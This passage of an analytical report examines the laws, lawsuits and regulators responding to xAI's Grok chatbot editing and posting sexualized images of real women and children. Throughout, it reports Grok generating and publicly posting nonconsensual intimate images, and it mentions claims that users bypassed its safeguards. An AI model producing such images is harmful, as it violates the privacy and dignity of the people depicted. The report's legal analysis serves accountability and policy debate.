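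Even when a platform accepts reports, victims may find the process hard to use. According to Fontana and colleagues, a 2026 study by Qiwei and colleagues of how victims report such images found that platforms' procedures were often opaque, hostile and ineffective. The FTC suggests that platforms let people report from the picture itself, number each request so that the person can track it, and explain any refusal. Much of this goes beyond the text of the Act, so a platform could meet the legal minimum with a form that is difficult to use.

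Nobody appears to have repeated the audit on X since May 2026. A repeat would be fairly cheap, and comparing its results with those from 2024 would show whether the new duty had made a difference.

### Did the new law reduce activity on other sites?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that deepfake activity on three forums grew after the House passed the Act on April 28, 2025. Using data from November 2024 through September 2025, they compared this activity with what they would expect from trends in the forums' other pornographic sections. On one forum, which they call Website A to avoid advertising it, the deepfake section had on average 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected. On Website B, the AI-generated section had 103 more posts and 11 more contributors. 4chan's "Adult Requests" board had about 3,300 more posts a week than expected. The researchers read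 the text of 1,000 opening posts from that board and classed 86% as requests for sexual deepfakes.

The study found no sign that the prospect of a new federal crime had reduced activity. It doesn't show that the law caused the increase, although that claim appears in parts of the paper. The MrDeepFakes shutdown could also have caused it. So could improvements in AI tools throughout 2025, which would increase posts in a deepfake section but not in the ordinary pornographic sections used for comparison. The method can't separate that growth from any effect of the law.

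The timing raises further doubts. Activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, around the time of a British compliance deadline and well before the House vote. 4chan was offline from April 14 to 25, so the comparison there starts during its recovery. The statistical evidence for 4chan is also weak. The researchers tested the result by treating each comparison section in turn as if the law had affected it, then checking whether the real result stood out. With only ten sections, even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in ten. On Website B, the sections for "Fakes" and "Celebrities" showed no significant change.

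None of this tests removal, because the data end almost eight months before platforms had to act on requests, and the researchers saw no evidence that the three sites were taking images down. The study is better evidence about deterrence, and suggests that people who already belong to these communities don't stop just because a law has passed, at least until they see someone prosecuted. Grok's users might respond differently, since many were not regulars on deepfake forums and X can link a subscriber's account to a payment.

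### False requests and over-removal

Before the Act passed, free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that its removal process would be easy to abuse. Someone who dislikes a lawful picture could claim that it is a nonconsensual intimate image, and a platform with 48 hours to respond might remove it without checking. Adult performers are especially vulnerable because their consensual pictures look like the material the Act covers. A rival or a stalker could pose as a performer and report her pictures.

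The Act's text gives these critics good grounds for concern. The 48-hour deadline is "not much time to verify a request", as Data Privacy and Security Insider points out. The Act protects a platform from claims over an image it removes in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Its removal section includes no penalty for false requests and no procedure for the person who posted the image to dispute a removal. US copyright law has both, and people still abuse its takedown system.

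A simple calculation shows what a platform that cared only about money would do. Let p be the chance that a reported picture really must come down, q the chance that the FTC would penalize the platform for leaving it up, and v the picture's value to the platform in dollars. The platform should remove the picture when:

p × q × 53,088 > v

Suppose a picture is worth $1 to the platform. If the FTC punished every failure to remove a violation, the platform would remove any picture with more than about a 0.002% chance of being one, which means nearly every reported picture. If the FTC punished one failure in a thousand, the threshold would rise to about 2%, and the platform would still remove most reported pictures without checking them. If it punished one in 100,000, the expected penalty for leaving a picture up would be at most 53 cents, so ignoring every request would be cheaper.

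The same rule can thus lead to too much removal or too little, depending on enforcement. Critics of the Act tend to assume that the FTC will enforce it vigilantly, while victims fear that platforms will ignore them. So far the record on X fits the victims' fear better, since X removed nothing in the 2024 audit, although it had no legal reason to act at the time. There are no public figures on how many requests platforms have received since May 2026, or how many were false.

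Defenders of the deadline can also point out that the Act covers a narrow class of pictures. A reviewer can usually see within seconds whether a picture shows nudity, and a political cartoon or a news photo of a clothed politician is not an intimate image, even if the politician objects to it. Taking down a lawful picture is also easier to undo than leaving up a fake, because a platform can restore the picture after a few days but can't make people forget the fake or delete the copies they saved.

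Those replies are strongest for pictures made by an embedded chatbot. A platform has to guess whether the person in an ordinary upload consented, but when Grok posted the picture, X can check the request, the source photo and the account that first posted that photo, so 48 hours is ample. Very little speech is lost if X wrongly removes a realistic, machine-made nude of a real person. The replies are weaker for adult performers, whose income may depend on the pictures that a false request removes.

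Congress could reduce the risk that people abuse removal requests without giving platforms more time. It could penalize knowingly false requests and let the person who posted a picture challenge its removal while the picture stays down. The challenge process would have to protect the contact details of the woman who reported the picture, because the person who posted it may be the man harassing her.

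The argument will matter more if Congress widens the duty. In June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a bill that would require platforms to remove AI deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Such a rule could cover the bikini edit that the Take It Down Act leaves out. It would also cover pictures with no sexual content, so platforms would have to separate parody and commentary from abuse much more often. Politicians would then have a better chance of getting satirical pictures removed.

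## Who can sue the company, and on what grounds?

The Take It Down Act gives the woman at the party no right to sue a platform that ignores her removal request, and it probably doesn't cover a bikini edit. To get compensation from xAI, she would have to rely on older, more general law, such as the rules on product liability, negligence and the commercial use of a person's likeness. Those rules have no nudity requirement, so they can cover pictures that the Act doesn't. But they weren't written with chatbots in mind, and xAI has several possible defenses.

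### Whose picture is it?

Social networks have long defended themselves with Section 230, a 1996 US statute that bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Several parties can be responsible for the same picture, so a company that helped create it loses this protection even if a user helped too. A judge who accepts the defense usually dismisses the case before the plaintiff can see the company's internal documents.

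xAI can argue that the requester created the picture. He chose the photo and wrote the instruction, and Grok's account would have posted nothing without him. xAI used similar language when it sued Minnesota over a new state law. It called Grok's output "images and videos that users create", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

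Two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California support this argument. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), the court protected a dating site where someone had posted a fake profile of an actress, even though the site's own questionnaire had shaped the profile. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), it protected a site whose automated recommendations and alerts helped connect a man with the dealer who sold him fatal drugs.

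Plaintiffs can cite a third decision by the same court, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com made people looking for housing state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter listings. The court held that a service helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The court still protected the site from liability for what users typed into a blank comment box.

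xAI would compare a request to Grok with that comment box. But the source photo shows a clothed woman and is lawful, and the request is only a sentence. The harm comes from the body in the finished picture, which xAI's model generated. A man who commissions a defamatory drawing shares the blame for it, but the artist is still responsible for drawing it. The plaintiffs therefore seem to have the better reading of the statute.

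At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect content that an AI system generates itself. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have said the same, though none of these remarks binds a court.

Treating everything a chatbot produces as the company's own content raises a reasonable free-speech objection. The company could be sued over any false sentence a user coaxes out of the chatbot, so it would probably refuse many lawful requests. The loss of lawful speech could be large for text about politics or public figures, but it is much smaller for sexualized edits of strangers' photos.

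The table compares an embedded chatbot with the two older arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who made the picture? | Who posted it? | Likely protection under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform that hosts uploads | The user, with someone else's tool | The user | Strong |
| Standalone tool | The company's model, at a user's request | The user, if anyone | Weak, but the company can argue that it didn't spread the picture |
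| Embedded chatbot | The company's model, at a user's request | The company's account | Weakest |

X was in the first row when users uploaded the Taylor Swift fakes in 2024, and Grok's public account is in the third. The corporate structure complicates this slightly, because X Corp., which runs the network, and xAI are legally separate. X Corp. could argue that Grok's pictures come from "another" provider, xAI, but xAI can't make that argument about itself.

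Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over something other than publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a car crash that killed their sons, blaming a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The court let the case proceed because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a dangerous product. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively applied similar reasoning to the state's claims that TikTok's features are addictive, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). That ruling concerned how an app presents other people's videos, so it supports suits over design in general but doesn't settle who creates a generated picture.

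### Is Grok a defective product?

Two lawsuits filed in January 2026 treat Grok as a defective product. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York on January 15. Her claims include defective design, defective manufacturing and marketing, negligence and unjust enrichment, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). On January 23, a South Carolina woman suing as Jane Doe filed a proposed class action in California on behalf of everyone in the United States whom Grok showed in sexualized or revealing deepfakes without their consent.

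A product has a design defect if its risks outweigh its benefits and the maker could feasibly have chosen a safer design, though the exact test varies by state. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove the maker was careless. She also doesn't have to be the customer, because courts have long let bystanders sue over defective cars.

In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Doe's law firm, Berger Montague, argues that xAI could have removed sexual material from Grok's training data, hired outsiders to test its safeguards, and checked both requests and finished pictures. The firm says xAI could also have stopped Grok from posting such pictures publicly, or let Grok delete a post when the person in it objected. The last two measures apply only to a chatbot built into a social network, so Doe is suing over Grok's placement there as well as its filters.

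The firm also quotes the standing instructions xAI publishes for Grok, which say that, unless other instructions apply, "you have no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". This is useful evidence of a deliberate choice, but the lawyers will have to show that these instructions governed the system that edited photos.

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often refused to apply it to ideas and expression, such as the contents of a book. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot app to proceed. That helps St. Clair and Doe, though it was an early ruling by one trial court.

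The type of injury is another problem, because these rules mostly compensate for physical injury and damaged property. Doe alleges severe distress, harm to her reputation and about five hours of unpaid time off work. Many courts restrict compensation for distress without physical injury. She has added privacy claims that don't have this limit.

xAI can also blame the requester's deliberate misuse. That defense is weaker when the maker could have foreseen the misuse, and journalists had reported this one in May 2025, more than seven months before Doe posted her photo.

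Finally, Doe has to show that a safer design would more likely than not have prevented her picture. Her lawyers go further and write that with proper filters the deepfakes "would never have been created", which no one can prove because every known filter misses some pictures. In OpenAI's tests, request and image checks together caught 96% of forbidden pictures. That figure covers many kinds of pictures, not only ones like Doe's, but it suggests that she could meet the standard.

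Her fallback claim is that Grok has a manufacturing defect, meaning that it departs from its intended design. That is hard to show for software that works the same way for everyone, but the claim becomes more plausible if xAI testifies that it never meant Grok to undress anyone.

Doe also claims that xAI used her likeness for profit. California's right-of-publicity statute sets minimum damages of $750 per person, so a class of 100,000 people could claim at least $75 million without proving what each one lost. Her lawyers argue that the weeks when anyone could make these pictures for free worked like a trial offer for paid subscriptions. xAI can answer that it never chose her photo or advertised with it.

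Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether it includes state publicity rights. The appeals court that covers California has limited the exception to federal law, so a publicity rights claim there still raises the question of who created the picture.

### Where the cases stand

Much of the litigation so far has been about which court should hear these cases. X's terms of service have directed lawsuits to northern Texas since November 2024. xAI sued St. Clair there on the day she filed her own case, alleging that she had broken those terms by suing in New York. In July 2026, a New York federal judge refused to delay moving what appears to be her case to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). The plaintiff's request for an appeals court to intervene was still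 pending.

KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* reports that the class action had four plaintiffs by its hearing on July 30. Three are X users, including a man from New Jersey whose shirtless photo Grok had altered. They say that Grok posted edits of their photos in the first days of January. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, which did not appear on X. Her claim therefore tests xAI's liability for generating images, while the other three claims also test its liability for posting them.

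xAI asked the judge to move this case to Texas too, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. It said that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about new terms and had kept using their accounts. Three other judges in the same district had already enforced the Texas clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshots of the sign-up pages. They added that the New Jersey man had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future changes.

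Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X was engaging in "a form of judge shopping", since its headquarters are not in the district it chose. In September, the judge refused to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

These rulings decide where and when people must sue, but leave open whether xAI is liable. Venue still matters to many targets, because a woman with an X account may have to sue in Texas under a notice she barely read. xAI would find it harder to enforce that requirement against someone who never joined X.

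### Pictures of children

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in California on March 16, alleging that a Grok user had turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits of Section 230* (Miller, 2026) identified the case as a possible test of that statute. By July, an amended complaint, probably in the same case, listed five children as plaintiffs. Two Arkansas families sued later that month over pictures of their daughters, who were under 15.

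The children don't have to argue about consent, and the pictures they describe fall outside First Amendment protection. But Section 230 could still protect the company. It has an exception for federal criminal law, which courts have generally not extended to lawsuits by victims.

In another proposed class action, from August, the plaintiff goes beyond missing safeguards and alleges that xAI reuses abusive pictures from Grok to train the model, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. To prove this, she would need evidence from xAI's own records. If she succeeds, xAI will find it harder to present itself as a neutral supplier of tools.

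### What the companies promised

States began with investigations and letters. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on January 14 and sent a cease-and-desist letter two days later. KQED still described the matter as an investigation at the end of July. Also in January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI asking it to do more to protect people, especially women and girls. Such a letter creates no new legal duty, but it serves as a warning that the signers may sue.

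Other governments have sued under consumer-protection law over what the companies told the public about their own products. These governments can argue that Section 230 doesn't apply, because the company itself made any false statements about safeguards, whoever created the pictures.

Baltimore sued xAI, X Corp. and SpaceX on March 24. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts the companies' rules with Grok's output. X advertised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and xAI's policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, while Grok was making and posting sexualized pictures. The city asks for civil penalties, refunds, the companies' profits from the practice and a court order to end it.

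The companies can respond that a rule against misconduct does not guarantee that nobody will break it. This argument is reasonable for most websites, whose rules govern what users upload, but it is less convincing when the company's own account posts the forbidden picture. A rule for users also implies less than a statement about how the product works, such as Musk's January 14 post that Grok was supposed to allow nudity only of imaginary adults.

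Baltimore's lawyers also argue that, regardless of what the company promised, the practice was unfair because people can't avoid being harmed by a tool they never chose to use. This claim fits the woman at the party better than the deception claim does, since the company's promises may have had nothing to do with why a stranger altered her photo. But it is also about the pictures Grok produces, so it may raise Section 230 again.

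Baltimore's complaint treats a post by Grok about "lapses in safeguards" as an admission by the companies. This is weak evidence because a chatbot wrote the post. But if xAI replies that Grok's posts aren't company statements, it will have to explain whose statements they are, since no user wrote that post.

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated suits on November 23. Virginia alleges that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Both states say the companies misled consumers about safety. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful, which is close to a design-defect claim.

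*Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) lists maximum penalties of $2,500 per willful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. The totals depend on what the courts count as a violation. Twenty misleading statements would cost at most $500,000 in Oregon, a trivial sum for SpaceX. If the court counted a violation for each of 10,000 consumers who relied on those statements, the maximum would be $250 million. Oregon has asked the court to count each misrepresentation, omission and unfair tactic separately.

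X's safety team responded that Grok and X prohibit nonconsensual explicit pictures of real people, that users had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, and that the company had since tightened them. Neither court has ruled on the claims. Virginia has one encouraging precedent. The Richmond court where its case is pending rejected TikTok's Section 230 defense in an earlier consumer-protection suit, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Richmond City Circuit Court Rejects TikTok's Request to Dismiss Case*.

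### Minnesota's ban and xAI's own lawsuits

Since August 1, 2026, Minnesota law has barred companies from offering technology that realistically "nudifies" an identifiable person by showing an intimate part of the body that was not visible in the original picture. Providers face up to $500,000 in liability, according to MPR News (2026). The state's lawyers read the law as covering a tool that puts a fully clothed man in a Speedo. On that reading, it could also cover the bikini edit that the Take It Down Act leaves out.

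xAI sued to block the law on July 27. It accepts that Minnesota may fight nonconsensual nude pictures but says the ban goes too far. It would stop an adult from editing a picture of herself, and could cover satire such as a politician as a shirtless strongman. It would also make a company liable even if the company forbids such pictures and punishes users who make them. Minnesota replied that people can still make consensual or satirical pictures by other means, including ordinary photo-editing software, and that obvious parody isn't realistic enough to fall under the ban.

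On September 4, the judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI hadn't shown the immediate, irreparable harm required, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar, told MPR News that it is still unclear whether the speech rights in AI output belong to the company, the person who writes the request or the person who receives the result. xAI's two possible defenses conflict. If users create the pictures, Section 230 is more likely to protect xAI, but the company has a weaker free-speech claim of its own. If the pictures are xAI's speech, the First Amendment might protect some of them, but Section 230 would not.

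Minnesota and Baltimore have a similar problem because their descriptions of Grok conflict. Minnesota argues that Grok merely helps users make content, citing *Dyroff*, which protected a website under Section 230, to show that the state's ban regulates a tool rather than speech. Baltimore argues that Grok is itself the creator. If a court accepted Minnesota's description, xAI would have a useful argument against Baltimore.

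xAI's own figures also serve both sides. It told the Minnesota court that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that there had been 244 arrests. xAI presents these numbers as proof that it enforces its rules. Minnesota presents them as proof that punishing users isn't enough.

In July, xAI sued a user for the first time, accusing a South Carolina man of using Grok to generate CSAM (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes*). The suit fits Musk's position that the requester is responsible, but winning it wouldn't clear xAI, because a user and a company can both be liable for the same picture. SpaceX seems to take that risk seriously. According to Minnesota's lawyers, it has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses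 from these and other legal claims.

### Jess Asato's claim in Britain

Asato sued xAI at the High Court in London in early June 2026. On July 28, Reuters reported that she was also seeking a court order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making ...*). She also wants damages and a formal acknowledgment that xAI acted unlawfully. Some reports date the case to June and others to July because they describe different steps.

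Section 230 does not apply in Britain. Asato's first ground is misuse of private information. English courts ask whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and then weigh her privacy against other people's freedom of expression. English judges have held that false information can also be private, which would help Asato if xAI objects that the pictures revealed nothing true about her body.

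Her second ground is data protection law, which regulates the use of information about an identifiable person, including photographs. This claim avoids some of the difficulties of the American product claims, because British law allows compensation for distress caused by unlawful use of personal data. xAI may reply that the person who requested the images decided how to use her picture. Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible.

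The court order could be harder to obtain than damages, because a judge would have to decide what "effective and permanent" means for software that changes every few months. If xAI complied by blocking sexualized images of anyone who looks real, instead of trying to recognize Asato, her lawsuit would protect many other people too.

### A new right to sue

The DEFIANCE Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give people a clearer right to sue over sexual deepfakes. It would extend the 2022 law on civil suits to realistic AI-made intimate images, and let victims claim $150,000 without proving their exact losses, or $250,000 if the picture was connected with assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on January 13, 2026, during the outcry over Grok. It still needs House approval and the president's signature.

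The bill would mainly help victims sue the people who knowingly make, request or share these pictures. xAI could argue that its automated system didn't know the person had not consented, and the bill would leave Section 230 in place. The bill would also exclude most bikini edits, because it covers only intimate images. A woman with a valid claim would still have to find out who requested the image. X's payment records might identify him, but she would probably need a court order to see them.

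## What can regulators do about the platform, the tool and the user?

A lawsuit helps only a woman who knows that a picture of her exists and can afford to sue. Regulators don't have to wait for her, and many of them can order a company to hand over its records before anyone has proved wrongdoing. But each regulator can enforce only its own laws, and different laws apply to the network that displays a picture, the tool that makes it, the personal data in the source photo, and the person who requests the picture. The table shows what the main laws outside the United States cover.

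| What the law regulates | Law | Grok's account on X | Grok's own website and app | The bikini edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | UK Online Safety Act | Covered | Outside, except for age checks on pornography | Only if the picture is illegal |
| The platform | EU Digital Services Act | Covered | Probably outside | Possibly |
| The tool | EU ban on undressing tools | Covered | Covered | Usually outside |
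| The data | Privacy law in Britain, Canada and the EU | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The user | UK offense of creating or requesting an intimate image | Covers the requester | Covers the requester | Unclear |

### Britain's rules for platforms

The Online Safety Act applies mainly to "user-to-user" services, where people can see what other users post. It requires X to have adequate systems but doesn't make it liable for every illegal picture. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X must assess and reduce the risk that people will come across illegal content, and remove such content quickly once it knows about it. The Act treats both intimate image abuse and CSAM as priorities.

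Ofcom contacted X on January 5, 2026, and opened a formal investigation a week later. The Act's duty to assess risks had taken effect on March 16, 2025, about six days before Grok began editing pictures in X threads. The Act also requires a new assessment before a platform makes any significant change to its service. Ofcom can therefore ask X for its assessment of the risks of letting strangers alter people's photos in public. If X never wrote one, Ofcom has a simple case. If X wrote one and rated the risk as low, Ofcom would have to show that the assessment was not "suitable and sufficient", which is more a matter of judgment.

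The investigation originally also covered X's duties to protect children from pornography. Ofcom found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. On October 14, Ofcom set that part of the case aside to concentrate on illegal content, without deciding whether X had breached its duties to children. It may return to that question. Ofcom said the flaw wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok, so the narrower case still covers the main question of whether X did enough to keep illegal intimate images and CSAM off the network.

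If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before a final decision. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious continuing failures, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from X, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom said in October that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year, but it had not done so by December 2.

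In October, Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on what it does when users report suspected hate and terror content. A similar report on intimate images would show how often X removes them, which researchers last tested in 2024.

### Why Grok's own website fell outside the Act

On February 3, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate xAI over illegal images that people created with the standalone version of Grok. A chatbot is completely outside the Online Safety Act if it meets three conditions:

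- Its users can interact only with the chatbot, not with each other.
- It doesn't search multiple websites or databases for its answers.
- It can't generate pornography.

Even when a chatbot fails one of these conditions, the Act doesn't cover everything it makes. The Act generally covers a picture created without searching the internet only if it is pornographic or users can share it with other users of the chatbot. For pornography, the company's duty is to keep children from seeing it, which doesn't help the person depicted.

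Suppose two men use Grok to edit the woman's party photo. One tags Grok under her post, so X's duties apply to the result. The other uploads her photo to Grok's website and keeps the picture to himself. Ofcom has no power over the creation of the second picture, even if it is far more explicit. If he posts it on X, X's duties apply from then on.

Parliament designed the law mainly for services that spread content between users, so this gap makes some sense. But it means the law doesn't cover the place where researchers found the most explicit material. The boundary is also hard to draw, because Grok's website lets people create public links to their pictures, and Ofcom did not explain why those links don't count as sharing.

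In February, Ofcom was still deciding whether to investigate xAI's age checks for pornography. Only Parliament can extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots, and the government has said it will look at how to regulate them.

### The EU's systemic risk duty

Every year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must identify the serious harms that could arise from their design and use, which the Digital Services Act calls systemic risks, and take steps to reduce them. On January 26, 2026, the European Commission began investigating whether X had done this for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

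The Commission is considering the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The last two risks don't depend on whether a picture is illegal, so the Commission could take bikini edits into account even where no criminal law covers them.

The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a special risk report before adding Grok features that would have a "critical impact" on the platform's risks. The Commission's files should show whether it received one. X could argue that it didn't expect the features to have such an impact. That would be easier to argue for the features added in March 2025 than for the editing button added that December, because by December journalists had reported on people using Grok to undress women.

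Vergnolle, who has studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it in its risk reports. X could argue that Grok is another company's product and doesn't belong in those reports. If the Commission accepted that, a platform could avoid the duty by having a sister company run its riskiest features. Vergnolle also found that X's reports discussed protecting minors mostly in terms of age checks and platform access, and rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item".

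The Digital Services Act has a gap like the British one. Bouchaud notes that the Act doesn't currently cover Grok's website and mobile apps, so harmful features can remain available there while the Commission puts pressure on X.

Vergnolle described the case against X as unresolved on December 3, and the Commission doesn't appear to have issued preliminary findings in it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced such findings in a different case that same day, alleging that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements. Meta can now read the Commission's file and respond, and a board of national regulators will give its view. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. X would face the same steps and the same maximum fine if the Commission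 issued preliminary findings against it.

The Commission could impose temporary measures on X or accept binding promises from it without waiting for a final decision, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), which tracks media law for the Council of Europe.

### The EU's ban on undressing tools

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that make realistic pictures, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. The ban comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

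A provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market, breaks the ban if it intends the system to make such material. It also breaks the ban if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no major technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second situation covers general chatbots. xAI can't avoid the ban by showing that most people use Grok for something else, and after January it can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen this use. Its case would depend on its safeguards. Under the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), safeguards don't have to be perfect, but they must match the state of the art and make such pictures sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also respond when people report misuse.

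That standard lets regulators compare Grok with its rivals. In Reuters' January test, Grok granted most requests, while its three rivals granted none. But Reuters didn't ask for nudity, so the Commission would need to run its own tests on the current version of Grok. The preamble also lists possible safeguards, including cleaner training data, training the model to refuse, and filters on requests and results. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a client note from the law firm Paul Weiss, advises companies that make image generators to revisit these measures.

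European lawmakers seem to have expected general chatbots to meet the standard by refusing some requests. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) in May that platforms would restrict certain requests, much as ChatGPT and Grok already refuse some.

#### Which pictures and which people the ban covers

The EU's definition of intimate parts is wider than the American one because it includes exposed buttocks and breasts. A picture of someone in an ordinary opaque bikini still falls outside the definition, but a picture of someone in a very small one might not. A picture edited to show the person in see-through clothing is more likely to count under the EU rules than under the Take It Down Act, because the EU preamble excludes partly nude pictures only if intimate parts "are not revealed".

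The ban is also wider because it can cover images that viewers know are fake. It treats a picture as realistic if the person's face or body looks credible, however unlikely the scene. xAI therefore couldn't defend a nude edit by arguing that everyone in the thread could see the request for it. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies.

The ban will rarely apply to the user who requests the image. It binds only providers and "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who sells the pictures might be a deployer, but a man who asks Grok to undress a classmate probably isn't. The police would have to deal with him under other laws.

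#### Enforcement so far

When an AI system is built into a very large platform, the Commission enforces the ban. According to the preamble, it should start with the platform's risk assessments under the Digital Services Act. X's assessments never covered Grok. But the ban also applies to Grok's own website, which fills much of the gap that Bouchaud described.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized ones face whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An undressing site with €1 million in annual turnover could therefore pay at most €70,000. That cap is reasonable for a small company whose filter fails, but less so for one that exists to make these images. Authorities can also order the product off the EU market, which would hurt such a business more than the fine,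 provided they can find the company.

Nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online on the afternoon of December 2, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The only site that seemed to be offline was subject to Estonian law. A study by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament, found that the ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October, including more than six million from the EU. Lena Schilling, a Green member who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the ban to a speed limit without cameras. One afternoon is too soon to judge the ban, but the companies had known since July when it would take effect.

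The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading through their services. Working through these companies could be faster than pursuing the operators, because a site that ignores EU law may still depend on app stores and advertising. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so providers don't yet have its final interpretation of "adequate".

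Vergnolle questions whether adding a new law was better than enforcing the existing rules more vigorously. In *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (March 2026), Seck and Maier had likewise called the surge a chance to test existing laws. This criticism seems fair for Grok on X, since the Commission already had the power to act, but for standalone tools the ban adds something that the Digital Services Act lacks.

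#### Britain's planned ban

The British government announced its own plans to ban nudifying apps on January 12. How much the ban would add depends on how it defines these apps. A ban on apps designed to undress people would cover ClothOff and similar services, but not Grok. To cover Grok's website, Parliament would need to adopt a rule like the EU's on foreseeable results and missing safeguards, or amend the Online Safety Act.

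### The personal data in a photo

Privacy law applies as soon as a company uses the source photo. A picture of an identifiable woman is personal data, so the company needs a lawful basis for running it through a model, however much clothing the result shows. This makes privacy law the broadest legal tool available. It covers edits that put a woman in a bikini, it applies to Grok's website as well as X, and regulators can use it to ask how xAI trained the model.

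Canada's privacy commissioner was the first to finish a case, finding in June 2026 that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. He can't fine X and xAI or order them to stop, but he can make recommendations and take the matter to court if a company ignores them. These limits help explain how the companies could refuse to suspend the image generator while agreeing to outside audits and regular reports.

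The British and Irish regulators have stronger powers but haven't reached conclusions. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, opened investigations into X and xAI on February 3. According to Ofcom, these cover how the companies developed and deployed Grok, including whether they had safeguards against harmful edits of people's pictures.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission began its inquiry the same month. It usually takes the lead on X for the whole EU because X's European company is in Dublin. It is examining four parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law:

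- the basic principles, such as fairness and using no more data than necessary;
- the requirement for a lawful basis;
- the duty to build data protection into a product from the start;
- the duty to assess the impact of high-risk uses in advance.

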